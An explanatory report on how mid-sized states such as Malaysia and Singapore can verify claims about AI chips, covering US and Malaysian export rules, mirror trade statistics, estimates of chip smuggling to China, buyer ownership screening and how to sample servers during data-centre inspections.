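# How Mid-Sized States Can Verify Claims About AI Chips, Computing Power and Models

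## What do technical agencies have to verify, and for whom?

An AI chip, also called an accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic that AI models run on. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia, which buyers usually receive mounted in servers. Only a few countries help design or make the most advanced of these chips. Many more buy them, host them in data centres or have them pass through their airports. Their governments depend on claims by sellers, operators and foreign authorities that a chip is genuine, that it is at the location given in its papers, that a data centre serves permitted customers, or that an AI model comes from the developer named in the contract. A technical agency, meaning a public body with engineering staff such as a customs laboratory or a cyber-security agency, can accept, reject or test such a claim.

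Chatham House, a British policy institute, uses the term "middle powers" for countries that cannot compete with the United States and China in AI but still try to influence how it develops. The narrower term "mid-sized state" is more useful for verification. It means a country that buys or hosts advanced AI hardware but does not control its design or manufacture. Malaysia, Singapore, the Netherlands, South Korea and Canada all fit this definition to varying degrees. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that Europe, Japan and South Korea supply lithography machines, memory and materials that the American chip industry needs. They also depend on American processors, models and cloud services. A country that supplies an essential part of the chain may still be unable to see what happens at the next stage.

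### From the designer to the cloud customer

A chip's designer, such as Nvidia, draws the circuits in a layout file and makes the first claims about the chip by publishing a specification. These claims cover what the chip does, how fast it is, and which category of the export rules it falls into. Most designers own no factory, so a foundry prints the circuits onto silicon wafers and vouches that the silicon matches the layout. For most leading chips, that foundry is TSMC of Taiwan.

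The foundry also has to know its customer. Under US rules, foundries and packaging companies must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip if its designer is not approved or authorised. In November 2026 the US government narrowed the ways to overcome that presumption, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

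A packaging plant then bonds the bare chip to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make. The finished module carries a serial number and, in recent generations, a secret key inside the chip that is needed to prove its identity later. Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro mount the modules, commonly eight to a server, and add processors, network cards and firmware from other suppliers. They claim that the complete server contains only the specified parts and firmware.

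After that the goods enter trade, and distributors, resellers and freight forwarders state on paper what is in the crate, who is buying it and where it is going. Some of these statements are lies. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Malaysian customs officers intercepted 30 servers with advanced AI chips, worth about $12.2 million, declared as electric components. But *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the American security think tank CNAS, describes smuggling as typically starting with a legitimate shipment to an approved buyer, after which the goods disappear into a web of resales.

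The route ends in a data centre. Its operator may own the servers or only rent space and power to a tenant who owns them. Either way, the operator claims that the machines are in the building and that it knows its tenants. A tenant may sell computing time to a cloud customer in a third country, who declares a name, a parent company and a purpose. That customer may train a model, offer it to a government and make further claims about who built it and from what.

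### Seven kinds of claim

| Kind of claim | Example | Who usually makes it | Where it matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | This is a genuine chip of the stated model, with this serial number | Manufacturer, server maker, reseller | Both uses |
| Location | The chip is in the data centre named in the licence | Importer, operator | Export control |
| User | No customer has a parent company in an embargoed country | Operator, cloud provider | Export control |
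| Performance | The chip reaches, or stays below, a stated speed | Designer, seller | Both uses |
| Absence of hidden functions | Circuits and firmware contain nothing beyond the specification | Designer, foundry, server maker | Procurement |
| Amount of computing | A customer used no more than a stated quantity | Operator, customer | Export control |
| Identity and origin of a model | The model is the declared one, built from the declared sources | Developer, reseller | Procurement |

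Writers on export controls use a shorter list. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, divides verification into end-location, end-user and end-use, and defines it as obtaining information to determine with high confidence whether someone has violated the controls. The longer list is necessary because a buyer also cares about matters no export rule covers, especially hidden circuits.

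The claims also go out of date at different rates. A claim that a chip is genuine stays true unless someone swaps the chip. A claim about its location can become false in a day, and a claim about who is using it can become false in a minute, since a data centre can give a new customer access without moving anything. A test can disprove the claim that hardware has no hidden functions by finding one, but a test that finds none does not rule them out in the parts it did not examine.

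### Export control and procurement

US export rules apply to goods even after they have left the United States. A company in the Malaysian state of Johor may need a US licence to sell an Nvidia server to its neighbour across the street. This requirement comes from *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Department of Commerce that administers export controls. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips to or within Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Buyers with a US headquarters or parent company are exempt if the seller reports the transaction.

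The same rule also covers whoever computes on the chip. A seller anywhere in the world needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the figure in US rules that combines a chip's operations per second with the bit length of those operations. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also covers a later change of use, even by a holder who took no part in the original sale, and still applies to a chip inside a foreign-made product.

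This was a change of principle. Before the rule, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), US controls did not bar a data centre from renting computing power to customers in places where shipping the chip itself would have required a licence. Wiley traces that position to an official opinion of 2009. The history is in some dispute. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had insisted in its May guidance that chips destined for companies with such a parent already needed a licence, and Morrison Foerster calls some of the new rule's assertions about past data-centre deals contestable. A host state can no longer tell from a chip's location alone whether its use is lawful under US rules; someone also has to find out who is using it and who owns that company.

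Host states have their own reasons to help, since countries that "tolerate evasion" risk import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the US export system under the US rule. Before that rule, on 14 July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, announced that all exports, transhipments and transits of high-performance AI chips of US origin would need a permit, as The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025) reported. The legal text, MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025), is addressed to exporters, intermediaries and freight forwarders. It relies on a catch-all clause, which covers goods that are on no control list but might be misused.

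In Malaysia, anyone who knows, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that advanced AI chips may be used for a "restricted activity" must notify the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) at least 30 days before moving them. Under MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller*, the applicant emails a form to the ministry's Strategic Trade Secretariat, which replies saying whether the shipment needs a permit. The permit application must include a re-export licence from the country of origin and the manufacturer's export classification, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips*. Malaysia's decision therefore depends partly on documents issued by a foreign authority and a foreign company.

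The directive is wider than the announcement in one respect, because it is not limited to US-origin chips. But a "restricted activity" is one that supports weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems, or a deal with someone engaged in such work, which is much narrower than "all exports". Baker McKenzie leaves open how closely the ministry will look at chips bound for a Chinese technology company for ordinary AI work, the trade that most concerns Washington. Malaysia kept the permit and notified it to the World Trade Organization in July 2026 (WTO, *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)*, 2026).

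The permit also covers only chips leaving the country. Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips and does not make data centres disclose their end users, Teoh (2026) reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, although people in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. On 1 December 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked in parliament how the United States expected Malaysia to enforce US rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips", and proposed that it give Malaysia a list of the importers. The same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim refused any conditions that would keep Chinese companies from investing in the country, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). An agency in this position does its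 checks partly for a foreign government, whose aims its own government shares only in part.

In public procurement, the state is the customer and checks on its own behalf. A ministry buying a cluster of servers needs to verify that the chips are the ones it paid for, run at the promised speed and have no hidden functions, and that the AI model is the one named in the tender. Unlike an export-control officer, it can write tests into the contract, open the machines on delivery and withhold payment. The sums can be large. In July 2026 the European Commission opened a tender for up to seven large AI computing sites, backed by up to 10 billion euros of public money. In Japan, Noetra, a venture that a government agency selected to build models for robotics, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia GPUs. Brookings, which describes both projects, notes that Noetra's cluster will remain exposed to US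 jurisdiction. Even after confirming that its chips are genuine, a buyer may still have to show someone else where they are and who is using them.

### Which agencies do the work

Trade-control offices decide on permits, as Malaysia's Strategic Trade Secretariat does for AI chips. Customs services examine goods and their declarations. Singapore Customs enforces the country's law on strategic goods, and its *Circular 01/2025* (2025) encourages companies to screen their customers and end users and to watch for warning signs such as abnormal shipping routes. The work of cyber-security agencies relates more to procurement. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security is part of the Communications Security Establishment, whose legal mandate includes providing advice, guidance and services to help protect federal institutions' information systems.

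Two other kinds of body have relevant skills. Metrology institutes, such as VSL in the Netherlands, maintain the measurement standards that laboratories use to calibrate their instruments. AI safety or security institutes test models. South Korea opened one in 2024 inside ETRI, a state-funded electronics research institute.

Some claims are not covered by any of these offices. For example, Malaysia's trade ministry visits data centres as part of its regular monitoring, but no regulation requires operators to tell it who the end users are.

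### Three grades of evidence

A claimant's own declaration is the weakest evidence for a claim, but governments still rely on it. For example, US licence conditions for chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, require the recipient itself to run rigorous customer checks to prevent unauthorised parties from gaining remote access. A declaration has some value because it commits the claimant to one version of events and can make a lie punishable.

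Third-party evidence is better the less the third party has to gain. Foreign customs records and independent auditors' reports may come from disinterested sources. Nvidia requires its cloud partners to supply some information about customers and to limit Chinese business to 49% of their services, but it is a less disinterested source because it also profits from the sales.

The third grade is the agency's own measurement, such as an officer reading the serial number off the module or an engineer timing the chip's replies to a signal. Even then, the agency relies partly on the company that made the instrument or issued the key inside the chip. Engineers use the term "root of trust" for the component that every later check assumes is trustworthy.

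Avellar assigns export checks to three corresponding actors: the exporting company, an accredited auditor and BIS itself. It notes that no system exists yet to accredit such auditors. The grades show where evidence comes from, but a careless measurement can be worth less than a good audit. Even a sound measurement can address a different question from the one people ask. Teoh reported that in November 2026 MITI had to explain that its visits to data centres where a company under suspicion rented space did not mean it had cleared the company.

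### Two errors, and why most alarms are false

An agency can err by accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. Accepting a false claim can let chips go to a forbidden user or put a compromised server into a ministry. Rejecting a true one hurts honest companies and their customers, and can be just as harmful. In June 2026 a US directive ordered the AI developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. According to Brookings, Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for all users, including those still permitted to use them, until the government lifted the controls.

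How often an alarm is right depends on how accurate the test is and how rare violations are. Suppose an agency checks the location of 10,000 chips, and 10 of them are not where their owners claim. The test catches 90% of false claims and raises a false alarm on 1% of true ones. It flags 9 of the 10 falsely reported chips and about 100 of the 9,990 correctly reported ones. About 8% of its alarms are right.

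In general, if *p* is the share of claims that are false, *d* the share of false claims that the test catches and *f* the share of true claims that it wrongly flags, then

share of alarms that are right = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When *p* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. For even half of the alarms in the example to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09%, so that fewer than one true claim in a thousand was wrongly flagged.

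A second test on the flagged chips is usually cheaper than a test of that quality. If it has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first test's, about 8 correct alarms and 1 false one remain, though the agency now fails to detect 2 of the 10 missing chips instead of 1. Independence is difficult to achieve because if a slow network connection caused the first false alarm, a repeat over the same connection will probably cause another. Avellar suggests avoiding this by using remote timing checks first, then a video or on-site inspection when something looks wrong.

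The agency can also focus its tests on claims that are more likely to be false. If it tests 1,000 chips that came through a suspicious chain of resellers, and the claims about 100 of them are false, the same test gives 90 correct alarms and 9 false ones.

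## What can trade records and company data show?

An agency can run its first checks from a desk, using customs records, public tenders, companies' shareholder filings and sellers' advertisements. These records are cheap to read, but much of the information in them comes from traders' own declarations. If an exporter describes goods as "electric components" on a form, that description goes into the customs database. The records are most useful when two parties with different reasons to lie have described the same goods.

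### Mirror statistics

A shipment from Malaysia to China should appear twice, as an export in Malaysia's statistics and as an import in China's. These paired figures are called mirror statistics. Juniewicz compared them for servers in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI in September 2026. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

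Smuggling would produce a gap like this one. An exporter in Malaysia who lacks a permit or a US licence has to hide the servers from Malaysian customs. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China, so the importer may have no reason to hide them. But honest trade produces gaps too, so the gap is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it. An agency would have to test the ordinary explanations before treating the missing $3.2 billion as contraband.

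One possible explanation for the gap is that the two countries put the same goods under different product codes. Customs services share the first six digits of a common coding system and add further digits of their own. No six-digit code separates AI hardware from other electronics. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses code 847180 as a stand-in for servers and 854231 for AI chips, but 854231 covers processors and controllers of every sort, and world imports under it came to $304 billion in 2023. If a Malaysian exporter enters servers as computer parts and the Chinese importer enters them as servers, the two countries' figures for servers will differ even though both recorded the shipment. An analyst can test for this by adding up all the neighbouring codes on both sides. If Malaysia's exports of parts to China exceed China's imports of parts from Malaysia by about $3 billion,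 coding explains the gap.

That would not make the coding innocent. Another 72 servers, which Malaysian customs seized in June, were falsely declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). The 30 servers from October 2026 also had false papers. The June servers were worth about 735,000 ringgit each and the October ones about 1.7 million. Few components cost that much, so an agency can sort declarations by value per item or per kilogram, though this fails if the exporter has also understated the value.

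Indirect trade is harder to trace. China's statistics list imports by country of origin (where the goods were made), while exporters' statistics usually list the last known destination. Suppose a factory in Malaysia assembles a server and sells it to a distributor in Hong Kong, which resells it to a buyer in Shenzhen. Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong, but China records an import from Malaysia. Hong Kong publishes its re-exports by origin and destination, so an agency can find the Malaysian-made servers re-exported to China and subtract them before comparing China's figures with Malaysia's.

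Trade statistics generally exclude goods that only pass through a country, and countries differ in how they count goods in free zones. Malaysian customs made both of the 2026 seizures in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's airport. To track such goods, the agency needs cargo manifests and Malaysia's transit permits. The origin rule can also make the gap too small. A server made in Taiwan and smuggled through Malaysia should appear in China's statistics as Taiwanese, so the comparison would miss it.

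Differences in valuation can explain only a little of the gap. Importing countries usually include freight and insurance in the value of goods and exporting countries do not, but even a generous 10% would add only $60 million to Malaysia's figure. Mark-ups could explain more, since Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can resell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. If every exporter had declared the manufacturer's price and every importer twice that, Malaysia's $0.6 billion would become $1.2 billion, and $2.6 billion would still be missing. Where both countries record the number of servers, comparing those counts avoids differences in valuation.

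Timing explains even less of the gap. Goods that leave in December may arrive in January, but over two years this affects only shipments at the start and end of the period. China's recorded imports averaged about $160 million a month. The agency can test for a timing effect by shifting one series by a month or two and seeing whether the gap shrinks.

So only coding and indirect trade could be large enough to account for most of the $3.2 billion, and Malaysian and Hong Kong customs hold the declarations that would settle the matter. This gives a host state's agency an advantage over outside researchers, and Malaysia may be about to use it. Alhadjri and Zain (2026), in *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, reported that customs and enforcement agencies would assist in the review.

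An agency can also compare the country's imports with its exports. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. A boom in either data centres or smuggling would cause such a surge. To tell them apart, the agency can subtract recorded exports from imports and check whether the country's data centres have enough space and power for the remainder.

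### Single shipments and purchase notices

Unlike national totals, shipment-level customs data often name the exporter and recipient of each consignment, along with its description, quantity and value. Commercial data vendors sell some countries' records. An analyst can search the descriptions for model names such as "A100" or "H100", look up the companies involved, and then search for their other shipments.

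C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that traces illicit trade, used such records to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, or $268,000 each on average. Some trails are short. All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) describes how Etron Vietnam Technologies shipped 8 and then 16 A100 chips to a Hong Kong company in 2024. A trade association's listing linked Etron to the website of a Chinese company with nearly the same name.

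The $13.4 million is less than half a per cent of the Malaysian trade gap. The two figures cover different routes and years, but they probably differ mainly because C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named. A search for "H100" misses chips that a smuggler declared as "computer components". Shipment data therefore give a minimum, and the shipments counted come mostly from people who were careless or saw no need to hide.

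Procurement notices can help identify the chips' final buyers. Chinese public institutions publish tenders and contract awards, some of which name the chips. In 2024, C4ADS, working with the New York Times, reviewed more than 100,000 such documents and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted Nvidia chips. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) covers contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026 and reports that universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips for 11.9 million renminbi, about $1.7 million.

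The restricted chips were often a few lines in a large order for many products, so an analyst has to read the item list as well as the title. The analyst then looks up the supplier. In one contract, a state-owned telecommunications institute bought four A100s for a "communications management platform". C4ADS used corporate records to trace the supplier to Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-linked technology group, and found that the supplier was not an authorised Nvidia distributor.

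A notice alone does not prove smuggling. One example that C4ADS lists is a Shanghai Maritime University tender for two A800 chips and ten gaming cards, which had not yet led to a contract. An A100 bought in 2025 might also have entered China legally before October 2022, when the US restrictions on it began. A serial number would help investigators date the chip, if they could get one.

The number of such contracts found also depends on which buyers are considered suspicious. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* includes purchasers on the Entity List (a US list of organisations subject to special export restrictions), subsidiaries of sanctioned defence contractors, and buyers whose names are hidden in the official data. It leaves out universities that do defence work but are not on the list, while C4ADS includes them in its search.

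Advertisements can point to chips before they are shipped. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* describes a reseller in the Chinese city of Foshan that offered 80 servers with Nvidia B300 chips on the messaging service Telegram in October 2026. According to the post, the servers were in Malaysia and would go to Hong Kong and then to Russia or elsewhere. WireScreen, which sells company data, matched the advertiser to a registered company and found trade records of its earlier shipments of semiconductors and servers to Russian companies. The reseller may have had fewer than 80 servers, or none. But the post gives Malaysian customs more to investigate than a trade gap does, including a company name, a chip model and a planned route.

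### Estimating the undetected part

Known smuggling cases are a poor guide to the total because successful smugglers stay out of the records. Epoch AI tried to correct for this and estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, so a faster chip counts as more than one. The central estimate would be about a third of all AI computing capacity in China. It excludes chips abroad that Chinese customers rent.

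The estimate combines two calculations, one based on the diversion of chips from legitimate supply chains and the other on their resale market inside China.

The diversion calculation starts from 12 cases in indictments and press investigations, which together involve about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for almost 90% of that total. In one, US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, equal to about 141,000 H100s, through a front company. In the other, the Singaporean cloud provider Megaspeed had about 50,000 fewer chips at its sites than it had imported, according to press reports. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations, and the Supermicro indictment explicitly describes only $510 million worth of servers as having reached China.

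Epoch AI therefore reduces the alleged amounts and then scales the result up for cases that nobody has discovered. In simplified form,

total smuggled = *A* × *r* / *d*

where *A* is the amount in known cases that plausibly reached China, *r* is the accuracy of the reports and *d* is the share of all diversion that has come to light. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro hardware, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips, went to China. The midpoints of those ranges, plus the smaller cases, give an *A* of about 192,000. With Epoch AI's median accuracy of 80% that becomes about 154,000. The rest depends on *d*:

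| Assumed share detected | Total smuggled, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,540,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 60% | 260,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

The full model repeatedly draws random values from every range instead of multiplying midpoints. Its median for diversion is about 530,000, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The detection rate alone produces nearly the same spread. Varying the accuracy of the reports across its whole assumed range, 61% to 94%, changes the total by a factor of only about 1.5.

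Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI uses a median of about 25%, influenced by estimates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Its main text gives a 90% range of 10% to 80%, but a note gives 10% to 60%. There is a good argument that the rate is higher than for smuggled drugs, since catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier deals. Still, using 25% instead of 50% doubles the estimate of total smuggling, and the evidence does not rule out either rate.

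The resale calculation in CNAS (2025) does not use the detection rate, but it needs other guesses. It multiplies the number of sellers in China by the chips each sells in a year, and adds an allowance for buyers who bypass the market. For 2024, CNAS assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips. The median result for both years together is about 700,000 H100-equivalents. CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The stock that sellers claimed implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS considers this figure patchy and probably unreliable.

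The two calculations roughly agree, which is somewhat reassuring, but they share evidence. Five of the cases appear in both, and Supermicro servers feature prominently in the press reports on resale. Epoch AI averages the two sets of random draws, which narrows the interval. This is justified only to the extent that the two calculations' errors are independent. Earlier estimates by CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk fall within the same broad range, but they add little independent support because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI built on the CNAS method.

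The Supermicro hardware cost about $31,000 per chip. At that price, or at up to twice that on the resale market, the missing $3.2 billion in Malaysian trade would buy roughly 50,000 to 100,000 chips. Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggling in 2024 and 2025 is 466,000 chips. If all the missing trade was in AI servers, which nobody has shown, Malaysia would account for roughly a tenth to a fifth of the smuggling.

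### Screening the buyer before the sale

If most diversion goes undetected, it is better to refuse doubtful buyers before the sale. The seller or licensing office first compares the buyer, its directors and its addresses with sanctions lists, allowing for different spellings of the same Chinese name. A newly founded company will pass this check because no list includes it yet.

The next step is to trace the owners. An analyst takes the shareholders from the company register, looks up each one that is itself a company, and repeats this until the chain ends in people, a government or a company with widely held shares. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a Singaporean holding company, which owns 60% of a data-centre operator in Johor. The Chinese company controls the operator because it can outvote everyone else at both levels, even though multiplying the shares gives it an interest of only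 36%. An agency that only multiplies percentages would miss this control, which matters because the US rule of November 2026 depends on where the ultimate parent is.

The method depends on registers that name the real owners. Some list only nominees, and shares can change hands the day after the sale. Even a long investigation can be inconclusive. C4ADS traced the owners of Megaspeed, which had reportedly imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, and concluded that they "may have ties" to China. That finding justifies more questions but would be weak grounds for refusing a licence. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the US senator Tom Cotton wants the Commerce Department to help Malaysia build a programme to screen the owners of new data centres.

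Screening also covers the buyer's declared use of the chips, which the agency can compare with records the buyer needed for other purposes, such as a lease, an electricity contract, accounts and staff numbers. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts. The roughly 80,000 chips in the Supermicro case would fill 10,000 such servers, which would need about 100 megawatts at full load, before cooling. According to the indictment, which Epoch AI quotes, the front company "did not have the capacity to store or use" what it ordered. Checking with the electricity supplier might have revealed this.

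This check works best against shell companies. A smuggler with a real data centre can pass it by showing the lease and the power contract, then install part of an order and sell the rest. The check can also wrongly flag honest new cloud companies, which, like fronts, are young, have few staff and place large orders before their buildings are finished. A reasonable response is to ask for the construction schedule and release the chips in batches as the halls open. Data centres that rent out their machines also have to screen their own customers.

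An agency can use these records to choose which companies to investigate and to judge roughly how large the problem is, but the records rarely show where a given chip is. Trade statistics report total values, and most shipment entries and contracts give a model and a quantity, so they don't distinguish one H100 from another. Even an invoice with serial numbers shows only where the seller sent the chips. If the buyer resold them a month later without declaring it, the invoice, the licence and the company's accounts could still match, and the agency would have to send someone to the data centre to find out.

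## What can an on-site inspection prove?

An inspector who visits a data centre can establish that specific working chips were in a specific room on a specific day. Export-control officers call an official visit of this kind an end-use check, because it is meant to confirm that the declared user has the exported goods and is using them as declared. A visit gives much weaker evidence about chips the inspector does not find, which may be in China, in a warehouse across town or in a repair shop.

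### From the right of entry to the report

An inspector first needs the right to enter. US officers have no power of entry in Singapore or Malaysia, so they need the host government to take part or the operator to agree. In June 2025, agents of the US Bureau of Industry and Security visited the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed with Singaporean law-enforcement officials, according to the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). A ministry that buys servers can write a right of inspection into the contract. A manufacturer can do the same, but its main leverage is that it can stop selling. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told US senators that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed after the cloud company seemed unwilling to let Nvidia staff inspect some boxed equipment, according to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026).

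The operator should get enough notice to have someone present who can open the racks, but too little to bring in servers from another site.

The inspector also needs an inventory list with a serial number for every server and preferably every chip. It should come from import declarations and the manufacturer's shipping records, because a list from the operator will leave out whatever the operator wants to hide. The list must also define its units. *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes internal Megaspeed records, reviewed by Reuters, that variously count "modules", "systems", "units" and "servers". One July 2025 order was for 249 modules with Nvidia's GB300 chips, at $804 million. That is $3.2 million per module, which is far too much for one chip. If a module is a full rack of 72 chips, the order was for 17,928 chips at about $44,800 each. *Megaspeed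 imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to Malaysian trade records, Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips in November 2025 at nearly the same price per chip. The two records probably describe mostly the same goods. An inspector who took 249 modules to mean 249 chips would expect far too few chips.

If there are too many servers to check them all, the inspector draws a random sample from the declared list, and the operator must produce each server in the sample. This can reveal missing servers. A thorough inspection also picks some servers from the racks and looks them up on the list, which can reveal undeclared hardware but not missing servers.

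At each server, the inspector reads the serial number on the case, opens some of the cases to read the numbers on the modules inside, and compares them all with the list. For the power-on test, the inspector starts the server from a storage device the agency brought, so that the operator's software cannot falsify the results, and reads from the firmware which chips are installed. The inspector then runs a short calculation of known difficulty on all the chips to check whether they run at the expected speed. The reading on the rack's power meter should rise accordingly. A dummy server will not start, and one with some of its chips removed will run the calculation too slowly. Firmware can still report a false serial number, which signed device identity is meant to prevent.

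The test is hard to run on a server that is working for a paying customer, because the server cannot stop without warning. Hardware in storage is harder to verify than hardware in use, because inspectors may not be able to start it on site. A GB300 rack, for example, needs liquid cooling and more than 100 kilowatts to run, which an ordinary warehouse cannot supply.

The report should state where the list came from, how the sample was drawn, every serial number found or not found, and any room or box that the inspector could not open. Another agency can use a finding such as "28 of the 29 servers were present and working", but a visit is not enough to support "the site is compliant", which may not be true for long anyway. US authorities have uncovered schemes in which companies removed the chips from servers after an inspection, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company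 with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. The same article mentions an accusation that the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek set up "ghost" data centres in Southeast Asia to pass audits and then shipped the chips onward.

### Replica servers in the Supermicro case

Inspectors who do not switch the machines on can be fooled by replicas. In March 2026, US prosecutors brought charges over the alleged diversion of about $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers through a front company. Prosecutors allege that when Supermicro's compliance team wanted to see the servers at the buyer's site, the defendants put non-working replicas there, and that the real servers had already gone to China (*Prosecutors allege $2.5 billion of servers. The loss is unbooked*, in the newsletter Second Order by TKN, 2026). According to the March indictment, the deception was also aimed at a check by the US Commerce Department.

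An inspector who only counts cases and reads labels could find nothing wrong in a room full of replicas, because anyone with a printer can copy a serial number onto a new label. To identify working hardware, the inspector has to run it.

The US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced a new indictment that prosecutors unsealed on 8 December 2026. It adds Shuwei Shao to Liaw and Chang, whom Second Order by TKN names as defendants in the March charges. Shao is a Chinese electronics executive who allegedly worked on behalf of Megaspeed, according to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). Liaw, a co-founder and former senior vice-president of the server maker, is awaiting trial. Chang and Shao are fugitives. A broker has pleaded guilty, but no court has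 yet ruled on the charges against Liaw, Chang and Shao.

The new charges also show how servers can stay off an inspector's list. Prosecutors say Megaspeed could not pass the server maker's compliance process. Around January 2025, according to Second Order by TKN, someone asked a broker to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company, with Megaspeed as the eventual buyer. The maker put a hold on Megaspeed in late February, but the orders allegedly continued. In April, a company in Southeast Asia received instructions to order 1,000 servers for a customer that prosecutors describe as tied to the Chinese military. An inspector who visited Megaspeed with a list of the maker's sales to it would not have looked for any of these servers.

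They may also complicate estimates of smuggling. In April 2026, Epoch AI treated the front company and Megaspeed as separate cases and added their chips together because they appeared to be different companies with different suppliers. Even if they are, some of the same servers could now belong to both cases.

### How many servers to check

Suppose that a share *f* of the servers on the list is missing. A server drawn at random is present with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* such servers are all present with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one missing server is therefore

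*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

To reach a chosen *P*, the inspector needs *n* = ln(1 − *P*) / ln(1 − *f*) draws, rounded up. For a 95% chance, this gives:

| Share of servers missing | Random draws needed |
|---|---|
| 37% (the gap reported for Megaspeed) | 7 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The size of the data centre hardly affects how many draws the inspector needs. A small one needs slightly fewer, because the inspector doesn't have to check the same server twice. If 10 out of 100 servers are missing, 25 draws are enough, compared with 29 in a large data centre with the same share missing.

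Inspectors therefore need less time to detect large-scale diversion than small-scale diversion. If each server takes 20 minutes, one engineer can check 29 servers in about ten hours and 299 in about two and a half working weeks. Even if all 299 are in place, inspectors can conclude only that probably no more than about 1% of all the servers are missing. An operator with 136,000 chips could still be missing 1,360 of them, worth about $42 million at the price of about $31,000 per chip in the Supermicro case.

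The formula also depends on a complete list. If an operator has 1,000 servers on the list but ordered another 1,000 in someone else's name and sent them to China, the inspector can check every listed server and find nothing wrong.

The inspector must also choose the servers at random. If the operator says one hall is closed for maintenance, the inspector should count the servers there as unseen and come back, because dropping them from the sample lets the operator decide what gets checked. The inspector should sample servers rather than individual chips. Chips in the same server are usually diverted together, so checking all eight in a server gives little more information about diversion than checking one.

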